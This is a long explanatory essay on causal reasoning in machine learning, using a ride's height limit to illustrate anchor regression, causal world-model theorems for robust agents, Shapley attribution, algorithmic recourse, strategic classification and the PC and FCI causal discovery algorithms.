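If the largest expected shift is D cm, the weight on height that minimizes the worst-case error is (36 + D²) / (72 + D²). This weight rises from one half when D is 0 to two thirds when D is 6, and approaches 1 as D grows. Ignoring age completely is right only for someone who wants protection against shifts of any size. In the example, a shift of 24 cm is already four years' growth.

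Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds this kind of compromise from data. It requires a variable, the anchor, that nothing else in the system influences and that goes along with differences in the training data. The anchor could be the park, hospital, year or experimental batch that each record comes from. The method divides a model's errors into a part that one can predict from the anchor and a remainder. When the anchor is the park, the predictable part is the model's average error at each park. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

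average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (predictable part)².

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for predictions that are too high at one park and too low at another. If the anchor affects the target only through the features, an infinite γ gives the causal coefficients.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the sum equals the worst-case error over shifts of the kind that the anchor produces in the training data, up to √γ times as large. If the camera records came equally from parks where children are 3 cm taller than the average for their age and parks where they are 3 cm shorter, γ = 4 would protect against differences of up to 6 cm and lead to the weight of two thirds. With γ = 16, the protection would extend to 12 cm and the weight would be five sixths.

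Their gene-like example shows the trade-off for the features themselves. When X is t units above its average, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 for every t. Ordinary regression has an error of about 3.2 + 0.44t², so it is more accurate until t reaches about 2. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a coefficient of about 1.29 and an error of about 4.0 + 0.08t², so it is more accurate than the causal coefficient until t reaches about 3.5.

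The method protects only against kinds of shift that appear in the training data. Training on parks that differ in children's heights, for example, does not protect against a camera that reads 5 cm too high. Somebody also has to choose γ, which means guessing how large future shifts will be.

Nastl and Hardt ran the same type of simulation and found that causal features were the most accurate choice in the new environment only when the shift was strong. They also tested 16 real prediction tasks, and models using all available features did better than models using only causal features on every one.

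### Predicting a cause from its effects

In medical diagnosis, the target usually causes the features, because a disease causes its symptoms. The usual term for such problems is "anti-causal". *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) uses this term and cites a 2012 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues for it.

The ride photo is a small example. Half of the riders buy one, so the mechanism is P(photo | admission), but someone who wants to infer from a missing photo whether a child rode needs P(admission | no photo). If a is the share of children admitted, Bayes' rule gives

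P(admitted | no photo) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 1 − a).

At the first park, the share of children who have been on the ride, a, is 54.8%, and a child without a photo has a 38% chance of having been on it. At the second park, a is 40.5% and the chance is 25%, although nothing has changed at the photo shop. What a model has learned about the effect can still be useful, because we only have to put the new value of a into the formula. In medicine, a would be the share of patients who have the disease, which often differs between hospitals.

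Blaas and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a third variable influences both the disease and the measurement. A high body mass index (BMI) can lead to thickening of the heart's main chamber, and it also affects the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording a model uses to detect that thickening. If patients at a new hospital are heavier, the relation between ECG and disease will be different. According to Blaas and colleagues, such models commonly use only the ECG, even when age, sex and BMI are available.

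The probability of disease given both the ECG and BMI provably stays the same as long as only the distribution of BMI changes, while the probability given the ECG alone generally doesn't. In one simulation, high readings indicated disease in one group of patients and health in a second group, which supplied 40% of the training data. A model without the group variable did worse than guessing when the second group's share rose above 80%, while a model that included it did as well as the best possible model for each mix. In another simulation, the measurement was such strong evidence of disease by itself that leaving out the group variable hardly mattered.

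The advice reverses if BMI has no influence on the disease and is correlated with it only through a hidden confounder whose link to BMI differs between hospitals. Including BMI can then make the model less robust than ignoring it. Methods that train a model to ignore BMI suit this situation, but they generally fail when BMI does influence the disease. They also assume that the disease is equally common everywhere, which Blaas and colleagues consider unrealistic for healthcare. An older population, for example, would probably have more heart disease.

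The proof uses a graphical test that also applies to the roller coaster example. The test represents the shift as a separate variable in the causal graph, with an arrow to each variable the shift changes. The relation between a set of features and the target stays the same if conditioning on those features blocks every path from the shift to the target.

In the causal graph, the move to the second park is a shift with an arrow to height. Conditioning on height blocks the path from the shift to admission, but conditioning on age doesn't. If the height limit rises, the shift has an arrow directly to admission, which no feature can block. If the photo shop raises its prices, the shift has an arrow to the photo. Admission has one too, so the photo is a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path between the shift and admission. A model that uses only the photo can therefore fail, and leaving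 the photo out avoids the problem. Whether a feature is safe depends on the expected shift as well as on the feature's place in the graph.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

Causal models can make an agent more robust, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result in the opposite direction. An agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

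An agent here is anything that chooses a decision to maximize some measure of success, called its utility. A classifier is an agent whose utility is correct predictions. The agent receives a description of a shift and returns a policy, which is a rule for deciding from what it can observe. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy for that shift.

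Richens and Everitt call the shifts local interventions. Each one changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't refer to any other variable, such as setting everyone's height to 123 cm or adding 4 cm to it. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these interventions, and with losing some of its usual inputs. The theorem further assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that success depends on, and that no single policy is best for every distribution.

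Under these conditions, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions require such exact coincidences among the probabilities that an environment drawn at random has no chance of being one. If the agent has a small regret δ, we can recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though some weak arrows may be missing.

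The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. An observer who knows the variables and how the utility depends on them looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent has to predict whether a child will get on the ride, without seeing the child. With probability q, someone sets the child's age to seven and doesn't interfere with anything else. Otherwise, the attendant is told to refuse the child. If a child whose age is set to seven has a 63% chance of admission, the overall chance is 0.63 × q. A perfect agent therefore switches from "refused" to "admitted" when q passes about 0.79, where the product equals one half. An observer who doesn't know the 63% can find it by varying q, noting where the agent switches, and dividing one half by that value of q.

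For six-year-olds, the alternative has to be an order to admit the child, because with an order to refuse, the chance of admission would never exceed 25% and the agent would predict "refused" at every value of q. With an order to admit, the chance is 0.25 × q + (1 − q), which falls to one half at q ≈ 0.67. The agent switches its prediction there, and the observer can work out the 25% from that value of q. The chances of admission for six- and seven-year-olds differ, so age must influence admission, directly or through something else. The observer next sets the height to 123 cm as well and goes back to the order to refuse. The agent now switches at q = 0.5 for both six- and nine-year-olds, so age has no direct arrow to admission.

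The observer then works backwards to learn the earlier mechanism, which is how height depends on age. It sets every child's age to seven, leaves any child who is 123 cm tall unchanged, and sets all other heights to 110 cm. (The theorem assumes a finite number of values, so heights here are in whole centimetres.) Only the 123 cm children can get in, so the chance of admission equals the share of seven-year-olds with that height. This share is far below one half, so the alternative is again an order to admit. Repeating this for every age and height recovers P(height | age), even though the agent never predicted a height.

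The rule "at least 120 cm" was perfect at both parks and contains no information about age, but it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem applies only to agents that would also predict well both when they couldn't see the height and knew only the age, and when they learned that the attendant was letting everyone in, and the height rule can't do either.

The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from ordinary data. A model with one feature and one label can handle known shifts in both only if it has learned which causes the other, but the training data alone generally fit both directions equally well. Richens and Everitt conclude that no algorithm can guarantee success without further assumptions or data from the new environment.

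They say the result applies to agents that are already robust to shifts in every relevant variable, and doesn't show that current training methods produce causal models. An agent that can handle only a few shifts may have learned correspondingly less, though they expect that part of the causal model could still be recovered from it.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the theorem but objects to the term "world model". The proof shows that an outside observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a separate component that represents the world or consults one when it decides. The post compares this with a classic theorem about rational choice. If someone's bets satisfy certain axioms, an observer can calculate a utility function from them, but the person need not have that function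 in mind.

The post's other objection is that the agent receives a description of each shift from outside, while real agents have to notice changes with their own senses. Richens and Everitt answer part of this by arguing that an agent that does well without the description could also do well with it, by ignoring it. Doing well without the description therefore requires at least the knowledge needed to do well with it. This defends the conclusion for agents that are robust to all these shifts, but it doesn't address how common such agents are.

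Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. The original theorem excludes a self-driving car, whose movements affect the traffic it must then respond to. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, extend the procedure to such decisions, for agents that always choose the best policy. The extended procedure recovers the mechanisms of all variables except those the decision directly affects. They also show that one robust agent can reveal enough about an environment to work out the best policies for the other agents in it. Their *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) applies the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent can observe only part of its surroundings.

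*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a parallel result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. An agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without knowing how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains the difference with a bet. Before making n attempts at an action, the agent bets on whether a certain result will occur at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 70% and n is 100, a good agent bets on "more than k" when k is well below 70 and switches to "at most k" when k is near 70. With a single attempt, it only has to know whether the probability is above one half.

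Nayebi requires low regret only on average over such bets, not on every one, and allows the agent to choose at random. The error in the recovered probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/√n, except for a term that depends on the average regret. He also shows that agents that can't observe everything need a memory that distinguishes histories requiring clearly different predictions if they are to perform well. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes up the same question, since the earlier theorems assume that the agent knows which task or environment it is in.

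Even a perfect agent of this kind reveals only the results of interventions. Nayebi proves that its behaviour generally doesn't settle counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in the same case if someone had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. An agent could know both cure rates exactly and choose perfectly between the drugs, but its choices still wouldn't show whether a patient whom the first drug failed to cure would have recovered with the second.

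## Why do causal features give better explanations?

When an attendant turns a child away, the parents usually want to know what would have changed the outcome. Suppose the park's website predicts from age alone who will get on the ride. It predicts that a six-year-old boy will be refused, and at the gate he measures 116 cm and the attendant refuses him. His age fully explains the website's prediction but not the refusal, because a quarter of six-year-olds get on. The refusal is explained by his being 4 cm too short, which also means that he would have got on if he had been 4 cm taller.

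Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* uses an account from the philosophy of science in which explaining something means giving a cause of it. The cause should also let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In this example, the boy's height lets us answer such questions correctly. He would have got in if he had been 4 cm taller, and at the same height he would still have been refused at age seven. His age lets us answer these questions correctly for the website but not for the gate.

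If the website used height instead, "4 cm too short" would explain both the prediction and the refusal. With a proxy such as age, the prediction and the refusal have different explanations, and people can easily mistake one for the other. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives the example of a program that rates someone's risk of long-term unemployment as high and lists "aged 56 or over" among the reasons. The age group did raise the rating, but a reader is likely to conclude that being 56 or over keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true.

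They also ran a field experiment at a European public employment agency. Counsellors at six job centres saw a program's risk rating for each newly unemployed person and could keep or override it. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating. When those included features that the counsellors considered strong causes, the counsellors became relatively more confident in their final assessment. This suggests that they compared the lists with their own ideas about what causes unemployment, although the experiment did not directly test whether they had misread the lists as facts about unemployment.

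### Dividing a prediction among the features

Lists like these come from attribution methods, which give each feature a share of a model's output. The agency used SHAP, a popular software package based on Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model, one goes through every order in which the features could become known, and averages how much the expected output changes when feature i joins the known ones:

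φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)].

Here v is the model's expected output when only the features in brackets are known. The shares add up to the output for this case minus the average output.

A model can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. One option is the conditional expectation, which averages over cases that match the known values. The other is intervention, which averages over all cases and ignores any correlation between the known and unknown features.

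Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a tiny example how much this matters. In terms of the ride, suppose half the visitors are four and half are ten, all the ten-year-olds are tall enough and none of the four-year-olds are. There are two features, "tall enough" and "aged ten", which are always equal, and each is 1 with probability one half. The model uses only the first and outputs its value. For a child with both features at 1, the expected outputs are:

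| Features known | Conditional expectation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| height only | 1 | 1 |
| age only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectations, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of 0.25. If we fill in missing features by intervention instead, height adds 0.5 in both orders and age adds nothing, so height's share is 0.5 and age's is 0.

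If the model used only age, the conditional shares would still be 0.25 each, but the interventional shares would be 0 for height and 0.5 for age. Only the interventional shares therefore distinguish the two models. Giving age all the credit correctly explains this model's predictions, but not the attendant's decisions, which still depend on height.

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with the park's usual visitors. The table divides two rules' predictions for the 116 cm six-year-old into shares. On average, the height rule admits 55% of children and the age rule 57%. Both refuse this boy, so the shares must add up to −55 percentage points for the height rule and −57 for the age rule.

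| Rule | Filled in by | Share of height | Share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 120 cm | intervention | −55 | 0 |
| at least 120 cm | conditional expectation | −40 | −15 |
| seven or older | intervention | 0 | −57 |
| seven or older | conditional expectation | −13 | −44 |

### The dispute over which shares are right

Janzing and colleagues argue for using intervention to calculate each feature's share of the output, because a program's inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations are outside the computer. They distinguish a child's true height from the number someone enters as "height". Changing that number leaves the other inputs as they are, so they recommend averaging the other inputs over their usual values. A feature the program ignores then always gets a share of zero. SHAP's original justification relied on conditional expectations, which its software approximated with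 the interventional average. Janzing and colleagues consider that approximation the right quantity and warn against "improving" it.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that intervention produces unrealistic inputs, such as a four-year-old who is 145 cm tall. A complicated model's output could be almost anything for inputs unlike its training data, and that output affects the explanation. They tested intervention and conditional expectations on simulated outliers for which they knew the correct explanation. Explanations based on intervention were wrong in a quarter of cases when the data had hardly any noise and in two thirds when it had more. Conditional expectations led to far fewer errors.

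In another experiment, they trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. When calculated by intervention, the share for sex was zero in the second network, although it treated men and women almost exactly as the first had. The conditional shares were similar for both networks. A defender of intervention could reply that the second network does ignore the column for sex. The disagreement is then about whether a model that can infer someone's sex from other columns counts as using it.

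*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises both approaches. Conditional shares depend on which columns someone chooses to include. If the records of the four- and ten-year-olds also contain a school year that always matches age, each of the three features gets 0.17, whereas each of the original two got 0.25, although the model hasn't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures. With intervention, a developer can manipulate the shares by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs, and the paper cites work that did this.

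Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their shares, and replaced up to ten of them with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. They then took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model had used a few genes from each correlated group and the conditional ranking spread the credit to others that the model had not used.

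Conditional shares measure what a feature reveals about the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. Shoe size, for example, reveals a good deal about who gets on the ride without affecting who does. The gene result therefore doesn't justify using conditional shares to find causes. Interventional shares could also take account of the correlations when Chen and colleagues used a different type of model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

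A third proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), fills in the missing features according to the causal relations among them. For the six-year-old, learning his age changes the height we expect, but setting his height doesn't change his age. The height rule then gives −40 to height and −15 to age, because age acts through height. The age rule gives 0 to height and −57 to age. These shares separate direct from indirect effects, but computing them requires knowing the causal relations. They still explain the model's prediction, so for the website only age would get a nonzero share.

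The dispute continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends intervention for debugging and conditional expectations for measuring how informative a feature is. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

### When a company acts on the shares

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still be a poor guide to action. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. They train a standard model on eight features and use SHAP to attribute its predictions to those features. Because they wrote the simulation, they can compare each feature's attribution with its true effect on renewal.

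| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewals | reporting has none; encountering bugs lowers renewals |
| Discount | larger discount, fewer renewals | small and positive |
| Advertising | more spending, more renewals | none |
| Sales calls | positive but too small | positive |
| State of the economy | positive | positive, about as estimated |

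The first three features are also the ones the model relies on most. Customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs, and they are also more likely to renew. The sales force gives its biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. These patterns are useful for forecasting revenue, but a manager who treated them as causal would wrongly conclude that bugs increase renewals and discounts reduce them.

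Some of this can be corrected with the same data. Advertising depends on monthly usage and on how recently the customer had an upgrade, and the data contain both. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, in which one model predicts advertising from the other features and a second predicts renewal from them. The method then tests whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more often than predicted. It finds no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85), which is correct.

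The same method fails for discounts. It still estimates a large negative effect, because customers' need for the product is an unrecorded confounder, like ability in the wage example. To estimate the effect correctly, the company would have to measure that need or give out discounts at random.

The estimate for sales calls is wrong for a different reason. The calls work partly by leading to other interactions with the customer. The model also includes those interactions, so it attributes some of the calls' effect to them. Leaving interactions out corrects the estimate. Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a feature when in doubt, since doing so is more likely to hide a real effect than to produce a false one. Colliders are an exception, because controlling for one can create a false link, like the one between age and being tall for one's age among the children on the ride.

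Attributions can also make an important cause look irrelevant. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, built a dataset with nine predictors and found that standard tools for examining random forests and neural networks gave little importance to variables closely related to the outcome. When attributions for the height rule are computed by intervention, age gets a share of exactly zero, so someone might conclude that waiting a year won't help. Vowels recommends using attributions only to learn about the model, and finding relevant variables by measuring each one's association with the outcome or by causal discovery.

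### Advice for people who were refused

A person refused a loan may want to know what to do next. Advice of this kind is usually called algorithmic recourse. A common approach is to find the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, explain why that change can be bad advice.

In their example, a bank grants a loan when

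salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. Changing one input at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of any extra salary. A raise to $85,000 would then also increase her balance to $28,000, and together these are just enough. The first calculation asks for a raise two and a half times as large as she needs.

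Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that doesn't work. A model of rice yields might recommend moving a paddy uphill, but higher ground is cooler, and the lower temperature could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended inputs alone is, in general, guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't influence any others.

Their alternative is to search for the easiest action, using a causal graph and its equations to predict all the action's effects. The calculation has three steps, which we can apply to the six-year-old of 116 cm and a friend of the same age who is 112 cm tall. First, we infer what is particular to each child. The average at six is 116 cm, so the boy is average and his friend is 4 cm shorter. Next, we set their age to seven. Finally, we calculate their heights, assuming each child stays the same distance from the average. The boy will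 be 122 cm tall and will get in, while his friend will be 118 cm and will have to wait until he is eight.

The age-based website would tell both of them to come back at seven. Under the same assumption, only about half of refused six-year-olds would be tall enough by then. The parents can't change height directly, but it changes as a result of something else. Karimi and colleagues put such features in a class between features a person can act on and features that never change.

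They also tried the method on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risky customer, the usual approach's advice was to wait six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the usual advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a graph that the researchers assumed, equations they fitted to the data and their own measure of effort, and nobody tried out the advice. In practice, someone has to obtain the graph first. *RecourseBench* (2026) provides a common framework for evaluating recourse methods, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) considers how to adapt the permitted actions to each person.

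Recourse in this sense succeeds when the bank's model changes its decision, whether or not the applicant has become more likely to repay.

### Gaming and improvement

So far the target has been admission, and thick insoles do get a child admitted. But the park presumably has a reason for its height limit, so it cares about more than who gets admitted. Suppose the safety bar only holds children who are really at least 120 cm tall. Insoles raise the measured height and change the attendant's decision, but they don't make the bar fit any better, whereas a year's growth changes both the decision and the fit.

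*Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as the use of methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. It connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, add a formal distinction. They define the improvement that a decision rule produces as

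average target after people respond to the rule − average target before.

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. People can only improve by changing something that influences the target.

Correlations don't show which features are causal. Miller and colleagues describe a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Past applications could look the same in both cases. Once applicants learn of the rule and start contributing more, the company gets better programmers only in the first case.

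Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules which encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph. Suppose that people can easily change one feature but find every other feature too hard to change. A rule that encourages improvement then exists only if that feature influences the target. Someone with a reliable method for finding such rules, or reporting that none exist, could therefore use it to test whether a feature is a cause. They show that solving a series of these design problems is enough to recover the graph.

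A good rule can use features that aren't causes of the target. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, and a student who raises it by cheating learns nothing. But if studying is the easiest way to get a better mark, the exam still encourages learning. In the paper's example, a rule based entirely on an effect of the target produces improvement when changing the cause along with the effect is easier than changing the effect alone. Choosing a good rule therefore requires knowing how hard each change is for people, as well as what causes what.

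"Gaming" also tends to imply disapproval, usually by whoever runs the system. Miller and colleagues cite the argument that people can have legitimate reasons to influence a decision about them, whether or not the target changes. Someone refused by a rule based on a poor proxy might well have such a reason.

### What an auditor needs

Causal explanations have drawbacks too. Admission to the ride depends on one direct cause, height, and one cut-off, so the explanation fits on a sign. The employment agency's model had 95 features, and a causal graph of unemployment could easily be as large, with hidden confounders and arrows that experts disagree about. Wan and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people think in terms of a few strong causes. Many would find a correlational rule like "seven or older" easier to understand and challenge than a correct causal graph of that size.

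Sometimes people need an explanation of how a program makes its decisions rather than of how the world works. Suppose an employer uses a program to screen applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it discriminates by age. If the program marks people down for being over 56, the auditor needs to know that, and a more sensible account of job performance would conceal it.

Interventional shares answer this question when age is one of the inputs. If the employer has deleted age but kept the year of graduation, age's share is zero, and the program may still treat older applicants much as before. Conditional shares can reveal this, since they also give credit to features that a model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model of mortality that didn't include body mass index. The index still received a share because it was correlated with features the model did include. *Statistical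 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both kinds of share in an audit based on US census data. An auditor has good reason to do the same, because the two kinds can miss different things.

Neither kind of share is enough to determine whether a correlated feature amounts to discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that people who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is. Some people call a feature a proxy if it predicts the protected attribute, as postcodes often predict race. Others also require that the model uses the feature, or that the decisions are associated with the attribute. A stricter definition requires that the model uses the feature *because* it predicts the attribute. Tschantz doesn't choose one definition, but warns that under the loosest ones an auditor could flag a great many features as proxies.

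The height limit would fail some of these tests because height predicts age, the attendant uses height, and the rule admits almost every ten-year-old and almost no four-year-olds. It would pass under the strictest definition because the park would use height even if height were unrelated to age. An auditor can't tell this from the attendant's decisions alone and has to know why the rule uses height.

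## Can causal structure be recovered from data?

The adjustment formula, causal Shapley values and algorithmic recourse all start from a known causal graph. The graph for the roller coaster is easy to work out, because anyone can watch the attendant measure the children. Biologists can't watch genes regulate one another in the same way, so they have to infer the graph. Inferring a causal graph, or part of one, from data is called causal discovery.

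An association between two variables, X and Y, is little evidence on its own of what causes what. *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz, 2017) lists three possible explanations: X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both. The way people collect data can also create an association, as with the tall four-year-olds on the ride. Researchers need other variables, assumptions about the noise, or experiments to tell these cases apart.

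### The PC algorithm

One of the oldest methods, the PC algorithm, relies on tests of independence. It is named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose a researcher receives thousands of the park's records with three columns, age, height and admission, and doesn't know what the columns mean. The attendant misreads the board for one child in twenty, so 95% of the children who are tall enough get in, and so do 5% of those who aren't. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) describe the algorithm's steps in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, and in this example they are as follows.

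1. Link every pair of variables, without giving the links a direction.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. All three links stay. About 5% of four-year-olds get in, for example, compared with 95% of ten-year-olds.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent given a third. Among children of the same height, younger and older ones get in equally often, so the link between age and admission goes. The other two stay, because taller six-year-olds get in more often than shorter ones, and older children are taller even among those admitted. With more columns, the algorithm would go on to condition on two variables at a time, then three, and so on.
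4. Look for colliders. If two variables have no link to each other but both have a link to a third, the third is a collider unless conditioning on it was what made them independent. Age and admission became independent only given height, so height isn't a collider.

The result is age – height – admission. The algorithm has correctly found that age affects admission only through height, if it affects it at all. It has found no arrowheads, because three graphs fit the records equally well:

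- age → height → admission
- age ← height ← admission
- age ← height → admission

In all three graphs, age and admission are associated but become independent given height. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. More records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these graphs, since each can produce exactly the same probabilities. The PC algorithm therefore returns the whole set as a single diagram. According to *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018), an arrow in the diagram appears in every graph in the set, while a line without an arrowhead stands for an arrow whose direction differs between graphs.

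The researcher can identify the true graph by using a fact from outside the data. A child's height can't change the child's age, which rules out the last two graphs. But if the researcher knew only that the attendant decides after measuring, so that admission can't influence height, the first and third graphs would both remain possible. An expert can often supply such facts, and researchers now also ask language models for them.

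The same fact determines the direction of more arrows when there are more columns. With the ride photo included, the algorithm finds age – height – admission – photo. Once the first arrow points from age to height, the other two must also point to the right, because reversing either would create a collider that the tests have ruled out. The diagram then shows that the photo is an effect of admission.

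Sometimes the PC algorithm finds the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow, even if the researcher doesn't know what the columns mean. Suppose some children wear insoles whose thickness is independent of age. Step 2 then removes the link between age and insoles. Both are independent of admission given measured height, so step 3 removes their links to admission. Age and insoles are both still linked to height, but they were independent without conditioning on it. Height must therefore be a collider, which gives age → height ← insoles. The remaining arrow must point from height to admission, since otherwise height would also be a collider between age and admission.

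Glymour and colleagues state that the method is guaranteed to find the right set of Markov equivalent graphs given enough independent records, correct test results, no unmeasured confounders and data that are faithful to the true graph. It can handle tens of thousands of variables if each variable has few links and the tests are quick to compute.

### When independence is misleading

Data are faithful to a graph if the only independences in them are those the graph implies. The perfect attendant from the earlier examples breaks this condition, which is why the attendant here makes mistakes. Without mistakes, children of the same height are either all admitted or all turned away. Admission is then independent of the photo given height, so the algorithm removes the link between admission and the photo. It also removes the link between height and the photo, which are independent given admission.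 The photo ends up with no links, although only children who got on the ride can own one.

Effects that cancel out cause a different error. Suppose the park decides to admit children who are at least average height for their age, so that the limit rises by 6 cm a year. Older children are taller, but they also face a higher limit, and half of each age group gets in. Age and admission are now independent, although age influences admission in two ways. The PC algorithm removes their link at step 2, treats height as a collider and returns

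age → height ← admission,

which would mean that getting on the ride makes children taller. If someone picked the numbers at random, an exact cancellation like this would be a remarkable coincidence. But the park designed the rule to have this effect, and other systems that keep something constant could cause the same problem.

With limited data, a near cancellation can cause the same error. If the height limit is 122 cm at age seven and rises by 5.5 cm a year, 41% of four-year-olds and 59% of ten-year-olds get in. The data are faithful to the graph, but the correlation between age and admission is only about 0.12. With 100 records, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect it almost four times in five, and the algorithm would then draw the same wrong arrow.

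Theorists rule out such errors by assuming *strong* faithfulness, which requires every association that the graph implies to be larger than some minimum. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) gives the minimum for PC as roughly √(log p / n), for p variables and n records. That is about 0.07 for 100 variables and 1,000 records, ignoring constants. Adding variables increases the number of combinations to test, so at least one association is likely to fall below the minimum. In the paper's worst case, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of records.

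The tests can also report an association that doesn't exist. A common one, based on partial correlation, uses straight lines to predict age and admission separately from height, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works for linear relations with bell-curve noise, but the chance of admission jumps at 120 cm. The partial correlation in the example is about 0.13, even though age doesn't help predict admission once height is known. With 1,000 records the test would almost always detect this correlation, so the algorithm would wrongly keep the link between age and admission, and more records would make that error even more likely.

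A more flexible test would compare children of similar height. But heights measured precisely enough are never exactly equal, and in a group between 115 and 125 cm the older children are on average slightly taller, so more of them get in. Narrower groups reduce this error but contain fewer children, so the test has to make an assumption about how quickly admission can change with height. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) states more generally that the proofs for PC depend on a reliable test for the given type of distribution. Even then, Glymour and colleagues note, faithfulness alone generally gives no error probabilities for a finite sample and no confidence intervals for the graph.

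Measurement error is another problem. If the records contain the inaccurate camera's readings instead of true heights, age helps predict admission, so the algorithm would keep the link between age and admission even with a perfect test. It would be a mistake to interpret that link as a direct influence of age on admission.

One wrong answer can also affect other parts of the graph. *CauTion* (2026) points out that errors in removing links lead to errors in the arrows' directions, because the algorithm uses the removed links to find colliders.

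### Hidden confounders and FCI

The PC algorithm assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. This assumption fails if the park's records include shoe size, because growth influences both shoe size and height, and nobody recorded it. Shoe size and height remain associated whichever other variables the researcher conditions on, so the algorithm links them, which implies that one influences the other.

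The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm drops this assumption and, according to *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), allows any number of hidden variables. In its diagrams, each end of a link has one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data don't determine which. Arrowheads at both ends indicate a hidden confounder.

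When the records include only age, height and admission, FCI leaves circles at both ends of both links. When they also include insoles, FCI puts arrowheads at height on the links from age and insoles, but leaves circles at the other ends because a hidden variable could explain either association. It also draws a definite arrow from height to admission, which holds even if there are hidden variables.

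FCI can sometimes show that a confounder exists, as Glymour and colleagues illustrate with four variables. In the park example, suppose hairstyles add to some children's measured height and some shoe brands run small. Hairstyle is associated with height but not with shoe size, so height doesn't affect shoe size. Brand is associated with shoe size but not with height, so shoe size doesn't affect height. Yet height and shoe size are associated, so something unrecorded must influence both, though FCI doesn't reveal that it is growth.

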